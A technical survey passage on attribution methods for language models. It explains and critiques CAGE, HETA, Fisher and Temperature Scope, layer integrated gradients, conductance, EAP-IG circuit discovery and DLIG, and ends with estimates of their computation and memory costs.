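*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduces CAGE, which can build on any attribution method, including integrated gradients. It works in four steps:

1. Attribute each generated token to all earlier tokens, both in the prompt and in the response. This gives a table with one row per generated token.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its total. Entry $A_{ij}$ is now token $j$'s share of the influence on token $i$.
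3. Multiply the shares along every chain of tokens and add up the chains:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

4. Add up the rows of $Y$ for the tokens to be explained, and keep the columns for the prompt.

The series ends after finitely many terms because each token can influence only later tokens. The same steps work with sentence scores, which the paper uses in its experiments.

Suppose a prompt says "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens. He gives away 2 pens." The model writes "He starts with 12. That leaves 10." The shares might be:

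| Generated sentence | "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens." | "He gives away 2 pens." | "He starts with 12." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He starts with 12." | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| "That leaves 10." | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Direct attribution of "That leaves 10" gives 0.3 to the sentence about giving pens away, 0.2 to the sentence about the boxes, and 0.5 to "He starts with 12". CAGE passes that 0.5 back to the prompt, with 0.9 of it going to the sentence about the boxes and 0.1 to the sentence about giving pens away. Their shares become $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.65$ and $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35$, respectively. The sentence about the boxes now ranks first, and the two shares add up to 1.

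Anyone implementing CAGE should use the matrix formula, because the paper's formula for a single token, applied as written, follows chains with at most one intermediate step.

The second step discards a lot of information. Setting negative scores to zero removes any evidence against the output. Dividing by the row's total gives every row equal weight, even if all its scores were tiny. A generated "the" that depended almost entirely on grammar would still pass a full unit of credit back to the prompt. Multiplying shares also assumes that influence passes on in proportion to those shares, which may be wrong. If the model would have written "12" in any case, the sentence about the boxes had no influence through the "12", however large its share.

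The paper supports the normalisation with an experiment on Qwen 3 8B, in which CAGE generally did worse without it. The exception was with a method that multiplies integrated gradients by attention weights, where keeping the scores non-negative but not dividing by the row total gave a slightly better result on one deletion measure (0.346 compared with 0.351).

The main evaluation used four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems and attributed the model's final answer. They counted a genuine sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was between half and one and a half times an equal share. Averaged over the models and five attribution methods, CAGE improved coverage by 40%, but the gains varied greatly by method:

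| Method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, direct | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| Integrated gradients, CAGE | 0.635 | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.580 |
| Replacing sentences, direct | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| Replacing sentences, CAGE | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.442 | 0.425 |

For integrated gradients, the average improvement was only about 4%, and coverage fell slightly on two of the four models. The measure is also higher when scores are spread evenly, so it penalises an explanation that correctly gives one sentence most of the credit.

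In deletion tests on three datasets, CAGE beat direct attribution in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. The advantage held for every method, including integrated gradients, which is better evidence that the chains add something. But the tests measured how likely the original output remained as sentences were deleted from the prompt. The model didn't write new reasoning, so the results don't show that the prompt affected the answer by changing the intermediate steps. To check that for an important sentence, a user can change it, generate several new responses and see whether the answer changes.

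### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, take a different approach to generated text. They object that first derivatives miss effects that appear only over larger changes, and they combine three quantities for each earlier token $i$:

$$\mathrm{HETA}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is token $i$'s share of the information that attention carries to the position of the predicted token. It combines attention weights across layers with the size of the vectors they pass on. $S_i$ measures how quickly the gradient of the predicted token's log-probability changes as the embedding of token $i$ changes (the curvature). $I_i$ measures how much masking token $i$ changes the model's next-token distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after masking. The experiments set both weights, $\beta$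 and $\gamma$, to 0.5.

HETA's formula mixes two targets, because the curvature is computed from one token's log-probability and the KL divergence from the whole distribution. A word can therefore score high because masking it changes the probabilities of other tokens, even if the predicted token's probability stays the same. All three quantities in the formula are non-negative, so HETA can't distinguish words that raise the predicted token's probability from words that lower it. For a longer response, HETA sums the scores for each response token, which doesn't trace chains of influence as CAGE does.

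Pramanik and colleagues motivate the curvature term with an unconvincing example. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, a baseline of $(-1, -1)$ and an input of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients give both $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of 0. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no change to explain, but they call the zero scores a failure because raising $x_1$ far enough would raise the output. The second derivatives at $(0, 0)$ are also 0, so the curvature term would also miss the effect of raising $x_1$.

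HETA's reported advantage depends heavily on the test. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a dataset of long-range word associations, HETA scored 10.3 and integrated gradients scored 1.87 on a measure of how the output responds to perturbing the input according to the attribution scores. On the same model and dataset, a standard deletion test gave 0.60 for HETA, 0.59 for the next-best method and 0.52 for integrated gradients. HETA also has a built-in advantage in tests that remove tokens, because one of its terms measures the effect of masking each token.

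Another test joined a passage from a story to a science passage that answered a question, and measured how much more attribution the science passage received. HETA scored 4.80 on GPT-J and integrated gradients scored −0.34. The published definition normalises the total attribution to 1, which limits the difference to between −1 and 1, so the reported figures must be on some other scale. The science passage always came second, which favours any method that attributes more to later tokens. Integrated gradients may have scored badly if their baseline inflated the scores of the first few positions, which were in the story.

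The KL divergence is the easiest of HETA's three terms to interpret, because it measures the effect of an actual change to the input. A user can compute it without the other two.

### Fisher Scope

Sometimes no single token is the right one to explain. A difficult phrase can have many good translations, and the word that the model happened to choose may have had a probability of only 10%. Liu and colleagues developed two scores for such cases, which they call Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope. Both start from the final vector $y$, which the model multiplies by $W$ to get the logits. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of slopes of $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $i$. The score is

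$$\|v^{\top} J_i\|$$

where $v$ is a direction in the space of final vectors. The user computes it for every input token in one backward pass, by treating $v$ as a constant and taking the gradient of $v \cdot y$. If $v$ is the row of $W$ for a particular token, the score is the length of the gradient of that token's logit. The two new scores use directions that don't require a target token.

An obvious way to explain the whole distribution would be to take the gradient of the KL divergence between the original prediction and the prediction after a nudge. This doesn't work. The divergence is zero without a nudge and can't go below zero, so its slope there is zero for every token. The first useful information is in the second-order term. For a small nudge $\delta$ to token $i$,

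$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} J_i^{\top} F J_i\,\delta, \qquad F = W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W$$

where $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities. The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the distribution responds when $y$ moves in each direction. Fisher Scope sets $v$ to $u_1$, the direction of length 1 in which the distribution responds most.

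If only two tokens, $a$ and $b$, have non-negligible probability, $u_1$ points along $w_a - w_b$, the difference between their rows in $W$. Fisher Scope then ranks the input tokens by the length of the gradient of their logit difference, $a$ versus $b$. With more candidates, it finds the most important contrast among them without the user specifying it.

Using only $u_1$ is an approximation. In Llama 3.2 1B, it accounted for about 37% of the distribution's total sensitivity on average, and the top ten directions together accounted for about 65%. Each additional direction required another backward pass, but adding more barely improved the results in an erasure test.

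Fisher Scope is most useful when several continuations would be acceptable. Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B translate Dante's *Inferno*. For "mondo", the model gave "world" a high probability, and the score was concentrated on the Italian word. For a phrase with no word-for-word English equivalent, the model spread its probability over several phrasings, and the score was spread over several words of the original. Explaining a single logit would have covered only one of those phrasings.

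The score shows how much a word could change the distribution but not in which direction. It also leaves out the overall strength of the response along $u_1$, so scores for different predicted positions aren't comparable.

### Temperature Scope

Temperature Scope explains how sharply the distribution is peaked. It splits the final vector into its length $\beta = \|y\|$ and its direction $\hat{y} = y/\beta$, so that the logits are $z = \beta\,W\hat{y}$. With the direction fixed, a longer vector spreads the logits further apart and makes the model more confident. If two tokens have logits of $\beta$ and 0, the first has a probability of 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 2$. Temperature Scope uses $v = \hat{y}$, which gives the length of the gradient of $\beta$:

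$$\|\hat{y}^{\top} J_i\| = \left\|\frac{\partial \beta}{\partial x_i}\right\|$$

Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for forecasting series of numbers, where the probabilities often form a bell-shaped peak over neighbouring values. If they do, the variance of the forecast is inversely proportional to $\beta$. In one example, the model gave substantial probability to about 20 numbers, and the true next value was "84". Explaining the logit of "84" highlighted only the inputs that favoured that number. Fisher Scope gave low scores to early values, perhaps because it also counts changes among tokens that aren't numbers. Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches of the series that resembled the most recent values, which the model could plausibly use to forecast. Liu and colleagues judged these patterns by eye, but both scores also did well in a test that erased the top-scoring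 tokens from ordinary text.

For ordinary text, Temperature Scope relates $\beta$, the length of the final vector $y$, to entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all tokens are equally likely. If the direction of $y$ is fixed, entropy falls whenever $\beta$ rises, so explaining one also explains the other. In a real model, a change to the input also changes the direction, and that may matter more. The normalisation layer that produces $y$ gives every vector nearly the same length and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight, so Temperature Scope responds only to the variation in length that these weights create. It can miss a word that makes the model more confident by turning the vector towards one token. A user who wants to explain uncertainty can instead target the entropy itself. Entropy is a single number, so this also takes just one backward pass, and its gradient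 includes changes in both length and direction.

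## What do layer integrated gradients and conductance add?

Integrated gradients on embeddings show which words changed the output, but not which parts of the network carried the effect. Two extensions score the units of a hidden layer, where a unit is one entry in the vector at one position. Layer integrated gradients follow a straight path between two states of the hidden layer. Conductance keeps the path at the input and measures how much of the effect flows through each hidden unit. Software also uses the name "layer integrated gradients" for the ordinary method on embeddings.

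### The three formulas

Split the model at the hidden layer, so that $F(x) = G(H(x))$. $H$ turns the embeddings into the layer's activations $h$, and $G$ turns those activations into the output. Let $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ be the blended input, and let $i$ number all the entries in the table of embeddings. As defined earlier, integrated gradients on the embeddings give each entry the score

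$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Layer integrated gradients run the model on the input and the baseline, record the two hidden states $h = H(x)$ and $h' = H(x')$, and draw the line between those:

$$\mathrm{LIG}_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G\big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\big)}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha$$

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced conductance in *How Important Is a Neuron?*:

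$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Each set of scores adds up to $F(x) - F(x')$. For the two hidden-layer methods, this holds only if all information from the input passes through the chosen layer. The complete set of vectors between two transformer blocks meets that condition, but the output of a single attention head doesn't, because other heads and the connections that skip the attention layer carry information past it.

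### Where conductance comes from

By the chain rule, the slope for an input entry is a sum over the units of the hidden layer:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Putting this into the formula for $\mathrm{IG}_i$ splits the score into one part per hidden unit. The part for unit $j$, written $\mathrm{IG}_{i,j}$, is the share of input $i$'s effect that flows through that unit. Summing $\mathrm{IG}_{i,j}$ over all inputs $i$ gives unit $j$'s conductance.

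Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the result by moving the sum inside the integral. The input moves at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which unit $j$ changes along the path. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

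Summing over $j$ gives the integral of $dF/d\alpha$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. The new form is also easier to compute than Dhamdhere and colleagues' version, which needed special gradient code that scaled badly. At each step, the software multiplies the gradient at the unit by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step.

### A layer with two units

Suppose a model has a single input $x$, hidden units $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$, and output $h_1 h_2$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients on the input give $x$ a score of 1.

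For layer integrated gradients, both units equal $\alpha$ along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The output's slope with respect to each unit is the other unit's value, which averages ½, so each unit scores ½. For conductance, the slope for unit 1 is $\alpha^2$ and the unit changes at rate 1, so its score is $\int_0^1 \alpha^2 \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}$. The slope for unit 2 is $\alpha$ and the unit changes at rate $2\alpha$, so its score is $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2 \, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$.

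Conductance gives unit 2 more credit because unit 2 rises mostly late, when unit 1 is already high. Layer integrated gradients do not account for this timing. Their path passes through $(0.5, 0.5)$, a hidden state that no input produces, since an input of 0.5 gives $(0.5, 0.25)$. Conductance uses only hidden states that some blended input produces, though in a language model the blended embeddings are themselves out of distribution.

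### Units that end where they started

The hidden layer's path under conductance can double back. Suppose $h_1$ is still $x$, but $h_2 = 4x(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. If the output is $h_1 + h_1 h_2$, it again goes from 0 to 1. Layer integrated gradients give unit 1 a score of 1 and unit 2 a score of 0. Conductance gives them 5/3 and −2/3, although resetting unit 2 to its baseline value would not change the output, because it already ends there.

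Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that such paths undermine a well-known claim about integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two related conditions. They took this from work on cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as its inputs rise, and without the cost-sharing restrictions, a path that doubles back also meets the conditions. Lundstrom and colleagues restore the claim for paths that never double back by adding the axiom that no input may score below zero if moving any input towards its real value never lowers the output. Conductance breaks this axiom in the example above.

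They also cite Lerma and Lucas, who found other single paths that satisfy all the original conditions, including equal scores for interchangeable inputs. The straight line is therefore the simplest choice but not the only one.

Their practical contribution is to sum $\mathrm{IG}_{i,j}$ over only part of the input. For text, this could show which neurons carry the effect of the word "not". In one test, on a photograph of two traffic lights, they removed the 1% of neurons in one layer that scored highest for the right-hand light. The attribution moved to the left-hand light, and the model's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1% by ordinary conductance instead scattered the attribution and lowered confidence to 0.939. This is a single picture, but the result is what one would expect if the scores found neurons specific to that region.

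### Does conductance find important units?

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three simpler scores. The first is the unit's activation. The second, gradient×activation, multiplies that activation by its gradient at the real input. The third, internal influence, averages the gradient along the input path without multiplying by any change in the unit's activation, so it can get the sign wrong. If a unit's activation goes from 0 to −1 and the output equals that activation, internal influence is +1 and conductance is −1.

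On 100 photographs, they switched off individual filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) and measured the drop in the predicted class's score. The drops had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient×activation, 0.79 with conductance, 0.49 with internal influence and 0.07 with activation alone. They argue that switching off one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient and so favours gradient×activation. In a second test, they picked the highest-scoring filters for a class and trained a small classifier on them. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient×activation. With 20 filters, the figures were 88% and 84%.

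Conductance therefore seems better at finding units that characterise a class, but a single gradient may predict the effect of switching off one unit equally well. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje also found, in an experiment on handwritten digits, that conductance predicted the effect of resetting a tenth of a layer's neurons no better than the gradient multiplied by each neuron's change from the baseline.

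Dhamdhere and colleagues also applied conductance to a convolutional network that classified the sentiment of reviews. Many filters contributed to each prediction. Most of them contributed to either positive or negative sentiment but not both, and some responded to negation.

### Why libraries hook the embedding layer

The LayerIntegratedGradients class in Captum, a widely used attribution library, runs the model on the input and the baseline, records the chosen layer's output for each, and interpolates between the two outputs. At every step, a hook (code that intercepts a layer's output) replaces that layer's output with the interpolated values, and the rest of the model runs as usual.

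For text, users normally choose the embedding layer. The hook lets them pass in token IDs and still interpolate between embedding vectors. The result is plain integrated gradients on embeddings, despite the class's name. Choosing a later layer gives the hidden-state version. A separate class, LayerConductance, computes conductance.

The choice of hook determines whether the scores include the effect of position. At each position, BERT adds a token vector, a position vector and a segment vector that marks the token as part of the question or the passage, then normalises the sum. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* shows two ways to hook these embeddings. Hooking the whole embedding module keeps positions and segments the same in the input and the baseline, so the scores measure the effect of replacing words with padding. Hooking the three lookups separately gives position its own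 scores. The tutorial's baseline sets every position number to 0, so the position scores measure the effect of moving all the tokens from the first position to their real places.

In the tutorial's output for the end of the answer, the token "kinds" scores 0.49 for its word vector and 0.85 for its position vector. The code rescales each set of scores to length 1, so these numbers don't show that position mattered more. The segment column repeats the word scores because the code prints the wrong variable. In the layer-by-layer analysis, the vectors passed to BERT already contain position and segment information, and BERT adds it again. Captum's *Bert SQUAD Interpret2* avoids this by interpolating only the word vectors.

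Llama and many other recent models do not add a position vector to the embedding. Their attention layers encode position by rotating the vectors they compare, so a hook on the embedding layer leaves position unchanged and assigns it no score.

### A position in a hidden layer is not a token

After the first attention layer, the vector at each position contains information from other positions. In "The keys on the cabinet", the vector at "cabinet" may encode that the subject is plural. A high hidden-layer score at "cabinet" could then come from the word "keys".

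The last layer of a text-generating model is the extreme case, because the model computes the next-token logits from the final position alone. The gradient at every other position is zero, so both hidden-layer methods give all other words a score of zero. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) found this pattern with conductance and attributes it at least partly to the architecture. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) also uses layer conductance but describes its scores as the importance of a "spatial slot", which is more accurate than calling them word importance. Captum's tutorial, by contrast, interprets its heat maps as showing that the question word "what" gains importance from layer one to layer nine.

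A user can check how much the hidden vector at a position still reflects the token there. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) takes the gradient of the hidden vector with respect to each input token, measures its length, and divides by the total over all tokens. If the token at that position has a small share, the position's hidden-layer score shouldn't be labeled with that token. To learn which words affected the output through a layer, the user needs the split scores $\mathrm{IG}_{i,j}$, which are indexed by both word and unit.

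### Edges between components

Many researchers want to know which parts of a model perform a task, so they sum the scores over positions to get one score per component. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use integrated gradients to find circuits, which are small sets of connections that reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one component (an attention head or feed-forward block) to the input of another.

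The direct way to test an edge is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", replaces what the edge carries with its value for "The key on the cabinet", and measures the change in the prediction. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing them all is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every effect from one gradient. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, averages gradients between the two prompts. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

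$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the output of $u$ on the original and altered prompts, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ is the task measure with its sign reversed.

This is neither layer integrated gradients nor conductance. It interpolates at the input, as conductance does, but multiplies the average gradient by the component's whole change. In the first two-unit example, with the sign set so that a positive score means a contribution to the output, the same rule applied to the units gives ⅓ and ½. These add up to ⅚, so completeness fails:

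| Method | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer integrated gradients | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Conductance | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| EAP-IG rule | ⅓ | ½ | ⅚ |
| EAP rule | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Actual drop when the unit is reset | 1 | 1 | |

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a model, and notes that recent benchmarks use subtly different scores. One of these scores approximates conductance well if the unit changes at a steady rate. For Unit 1, which does change at a steady rate, that score and conductance agree.

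Hanna and colleagues built circuits for six tasks on GPT-2 small, with five steps per score. They ran each circuit with all edges outside it set to their values for the altered prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matched the full model, and 0 means it did no better than the model on the altered prompt.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of two people receives an object | EAP and EAP-IG both level off at 0.6; patching exceeds 0.8 |
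| Pronoun after a stereotyped profession | Both exceed 0.8 |
| A later year than the one given | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Country for a capital city | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 |
| Verb that agrees with its subject | EAP fails below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG succeeds |
| Category of a noun | EAP reaches about half at 2,000 edges; EAP-IG does much better |

EAP-IG never did worse than EAP when both used the task measure, and the pattern held in two larger models. The reason is less clear, because EAP-IG ranked the 50 or so most important edges better but did not consistently estimate the true patching effects with less error. Averaging the gradients on the original and altered prompts, with no points in between, did as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using the altered prompt as well as the original, and little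 from the path between them.

Averaging also allows the KL divergence from the original prediction as the target. EAP can't use this target because of the zero slope described earlier, but the slope is nonzero on the blended prompts.

Later benchmarks support interpolating at the input. *MIB* (2025) compared EAP-IG with a version that interpolates each layer's activations separately, which takes more compute in deeper models. Input interpolation scored higher in nine of eleven combinations of model and task, tied in one and scored lower in one. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) shows that the benefit of integrated gradients over gradient×input depends on the task. When it scored attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the two methods performed similarly on four grammar tasks, with scores between 1.10 and 1.27. On four arithmetic tasks, integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20 and gradient×input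 only 0.14.

The method is now a standard tool. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to four models, including Gemma 3 4B, and kept the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and both forms of EAP-IG need an altered prompt that lines up with the original, which rules out many open-ended tasks.

### Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients

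Aswal and Hudelot's method for masked-diffusion models, Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG), applies layer integrated gradients at a chosen layer and denoising step. It runs the model twice at that step, once with the real prompt and once with the mask tokens it was trained on in place of the prompt, while keeping the text generated so far. The path joins the two hidden states:

$$\mathrm{DLIG} = (a - a')\odot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\,d\alpha$$

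Here $a$ and $a'$ are the layer's activations with and without the prompt, $F_t$ is the target at step $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.

The scores add up to the prompt's whole effect only across all positions, including the generated ones. Attention has already moved some of the prompt's information to the generated positions, and their share of the total score grows with depth. In one example, the scores on prompt words were largest in shallow layers and faded in deeper ones, but the architecture would produce this pattern whatever the model was doing.

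Aswal and Hudelot tested DLIG on DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model, using 64 denoising steps. In the first task, the model judged whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It answered "yes" too often. It was correct in 91% of cases where the meaning was the same but only 36% where it differed. As a possible explanation, Aswal and Hudelot tested whether "yes" and "no" answers drew on different layers. The average attribution depth was 7.02 for "yes" and 7.01 for "no", which counts against that explanation. The answer probabilities, which can be read without computing gradients, did differ. The model strongly favoured "yes" from the first step and barely favoured "no".

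In the second task, the model filled in the third sentence of a five-sentence story. Sentences before the gap received slightly more attribution than sentences after it, 34.2 against 32.5 on average. Aswal and Hudelot report that reliance on context grows late in denoising, but the full series mostly falls:

| Denoising step | 1 | 15 | 31 | 45 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories scored | 124 | 880 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
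| Mean attribution to context | 102.0 | 77.0 | 61.9 | 58.9 | 63.9 |

The early averages cover only stories in which the model had already filled in a word, so part of the fall may come from the changing sample. The paper also reports that the correlation between context attribution and sentence quality strengthens during denoising. However, the amount of attribution did not distinguish the better half of the stories from the worse half at any step.

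In the third task, the model was given a list of facts, such as "every yerpus is a shumpus", and asked which of two categories a subject belonged to. Aswal and Hudelot attributed the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. The share of positive attribution on the facts needed for the right answer was 15 percentage points above chance when the model was right and 14 points above when it was wrong. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model finds the relevant facts even when it fails, and that its errors come from how it uses them.

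Word matching could also explain, more simply, why the scores rose from the first fact in the chain to the last. The right answer names a category that appears in the last fact, so a model that links matching words would give that fact a high score whether or not it followed the chain. The comparison with randomly chosen facts doesn't control for this, because random facts need not contain the answer's name. Removing an early fact and rerunning the model would show whether it relied on more than the matching word.

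## How much computation and how many steps does a large model need?

Each step of integrated gradients runs the whole model forwards and backwards. That takes milliseconds for a BERT classifier and a one-sentence review, but for a model with billions of parameters and a page-long prompt, some of the methods described above require too much computation for routine use.

### Counting the operations

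Most of a language model's parameters are entries in matrices. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, each entry takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass over $n$ tokens with $P$ parameters therefore takes about $2Pn$ operations.

A backward pass to the inputs takes about as many. If a layer computes $y = Wx$ and $g$ is the gradient with respect to $y$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is $W^{\top}g$, which uses each entry of $W$ once more. Training also computes a gradient for $W$ itself, which costs another $2Pn$, but attribution doesn't need it. One gradient therefore takes

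$$2Pn + 2Pn = 4Pn$$

operations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200, that is $4 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 1{,}200 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{13}$. The table gives the cost of other calculations on the same text. The times assume a GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second, a realistic rate for a data-centre GPU.

| Calculation | Passes | Operations | Time |
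|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient for the whole answer | 1 gradient | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 0.4 seconds |
| Integrated gradients for the whole answer, 50 steps | 50 gradients | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 19 seconds |
| Occlusion of every prompt token | 1,001 forward passes | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 3 minutes |
| Integrated gradients for each answer token separately, 50 steps | 10,000 gradients | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 hour |
| Sequential method on every prompt token, 50 steps | 50,000 gradients | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 5 hours |

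Explaining each token of a 200-token answer separately takes about 180 times as much computation as explaining the tokens' summed log-probability. The factor is below 200 because the input for an early answer token is shorter. Methods such as CAGE require this extra computation because they need a row of scores for every generated token. In an autoregressive model, later tokens can't affect earlier predictions, so one forward pass per integration step can serve all 200 targets. That roughly halves the computation, but each step still needs 200 backward passes.

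The sequential method costs 100 times as much as occlusion for the same summed scores.

Occlusion takes less computation than ordinary integrated gradients when the prompt is short. It needs one forward pass per prompt token, while integrated gradients with $m$ steps take as much computation as $2m$ forward passes. With 50 steps, occlusion therefore takes less computation for prompts of up to about 100 tokens.

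These figures leave out the computation for comparing every pair of positions in the attention layers, which grows with the square of the text's length. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this adds about 4% at 1,200 tokens and about 100% at about 30,000 tokens.

### Measured times

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) timed several methods on film reviews. The slowest was value zeroing, which needs many forward passes because it measures the effect of zeroing each token's representation.

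| Seconds per review | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Gradient×input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| Value zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

Reading attention weights takes only a forward pass. On Llama, gradient×input took twice as long, which matches the operation count. Integrated gradients took about ten times as long as gradient×input rather than the expected 16 times, probably because the software processed eight steps at once.

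On tweets of 2 to 14 tokens, Aghababaei and colleagues measured 4.66 seconds per text for the sequential method, against 0.45 seconds for plain integrated gradients. The ratio of about ten is close to the number of tokens in a text, as expected. On longer texts the method becomes too slow to be practical, even for small models. Enguehard needed around five days to run it on 2,000 full-length film reviews with BERT on one Nvidia T4, an older data-centre GPU, or about three and a half minutes per review. BERT has roughly a seventieth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B.

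Running time follows the operation count less closely for very short inputs. Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass on a short translation prompt, using a workstation GPU with parameter gradients switched off. The arithmetic should take equally long in both directions, so software overhead in the forward pass probably accounts for much of the difference.

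Large studies repeat this computation for thousands of texts or targets. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), which relates language models to brain activity, used between 1,148 and 1,890 hours on an H100 GPU for each of three gradient methods. The study mostly used models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to limit computation. Gradient×input took the longest and integrated gradients the shortest, even though integrated gradients needs more computation per text, so the totals must cover different amounts of work.

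Gradient attribution also works on much larger models. Huang and Chan ran gradient×input, integrated gradients and value zeroing on Llama 3.1 70B, using a single 80 GB A100 GPU. The weights alone would fill 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so Huang and Chan stored them at 4 bits per parameter, or 35 GB in total. Each gradient takes almost nine times as many operations as on the 8-billion-parameter model.

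### Memory

Memory is often a tighter limit than running time. Generating text requires little memory beyond the weights and a cache of earlier positions, but a backward pass also needs many of the activations that the forward pass computed. By a rough count, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model must store about 60,000 numbers per token in each layer. With 16-bit numbers, 32 layers and 1,200 tokens, that comes to 4.6 GB, in addition to 16 GB for the weights.

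The steps of integrated gradients don't depend on each other, so software can process several blended inputs in one batch. This uses more of the GPU's capacity but multiplies the activation memory. Eight steps at once need about 37 GB, and all 50 would need 230 GB. Smaller batches give the same scores apart from rounding, because the software only keeps a running sum of the gradients. Huang and Chan used batches of eight, and Interpreto defaults to four.

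Activation checkpointing saves more memory by keeping only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. In the example, this cuts the stored activations from 4.6 GB to about 0.5 GB. The recomputation amounts to a second forward pass, so one gradient takes $6Pn$ operations instead of $4Pn$.

Users should also switch off parameter gradients, which would otherwise take up another 16 GB. They should switch off the cache that speeds up text generation too, since attribution doesn't use it. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) combined these settings with checkpointing, 16-bit numbers and smaller images to run two gradient methods for a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

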